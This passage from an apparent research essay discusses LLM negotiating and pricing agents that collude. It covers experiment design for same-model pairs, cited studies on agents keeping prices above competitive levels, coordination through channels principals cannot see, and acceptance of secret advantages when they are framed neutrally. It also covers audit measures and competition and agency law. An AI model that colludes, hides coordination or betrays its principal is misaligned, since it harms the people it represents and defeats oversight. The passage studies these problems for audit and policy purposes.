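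The test works only if the agents can reduce the total. If they negotiate only a price, every deal is worth $40 and only an impasse can lower the total. The negotiations should therefore include costs of delay, several terms, and some machines that the buyer shouldn't buy. Only some of the agents should know which model they face, because Kundu's models reacted strongly when told about a similarity.

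Some of the data needed to compare same-model and different-model pairs may already exist. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) had five models buy and sell the same 600 products, both with one another and with themselves. *PieArena* (2026) also swaps the roles and varies which model speaks first. Li and Shi tested a small agent they had trained against two other models, and it failed 33 times out of 108 against Claude Sonnet and 49 times against Gemini 3 Flash. The opponent's model evidently affects the result, but the agent was built on a Qwen model, so the comparison had no same-model pair.

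### Audits and legal responsibility

A seller who suspects collusion can usually inspect only her own agent's records. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that when agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach. A marketplace that kept both agents' records could check, for instance, how long the agents kept talking after one had made an offer that suited both principals.

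Reading the agents' stated reasoning won't be enough to guard against collusion. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) studied nine models as competing sellers. The model whose stated reasoning best matched how it set prices still kept them above the competitive level. Agents might also coordinate through channels that the people they represent can't see. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) found that models which refuse a secret advantage described as unfair will accept it when it is described neutrally.

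Auditors therefore need to look at results as well. Liang and Xu propose judging negotiating agents on how much gain is left after delay, who gets it, and how often an agent accepts a loss-making contract. These measures would catch the delay and the pointless sale in the table above, but not the hidden fees. Telling agents not to collude may achieve little. Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion between sellers, but outside enforcement did.

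Competition law fits these cases poorly because it generally requires an agreement, and software can keep prices high without one. Companies still shouldn't count on that as a defence. Fish and colleagues quote a May 2026 speech by Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who said, "'The model did it' is not compliance." The speech suggests that prosecutors expect firms to understand their own pricing software, though it doesn't carry the weight of a court ruling. Deciding which firm to blame may be harder. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest prices but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents that priced just below it. A rule against leading prices upward would therefore miss the firms that gained most.

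A principal whose agent betrayed her would look to agency law. The duties that *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* tests, such as loyalty and confidentiality, come from the American Law Institute's 2006 statement of that law. A human agent who breaks them can be made to pay, but a program can't, so the principal would have to pursue the company that supplied or operated it. Her contract with that company would probably decide much of the case. A broker who secretly worked for both the buyer and the seller would plainly be disloyal, but it is much less clear whether a company is disloyal when it rents each of them a copy of the same model.
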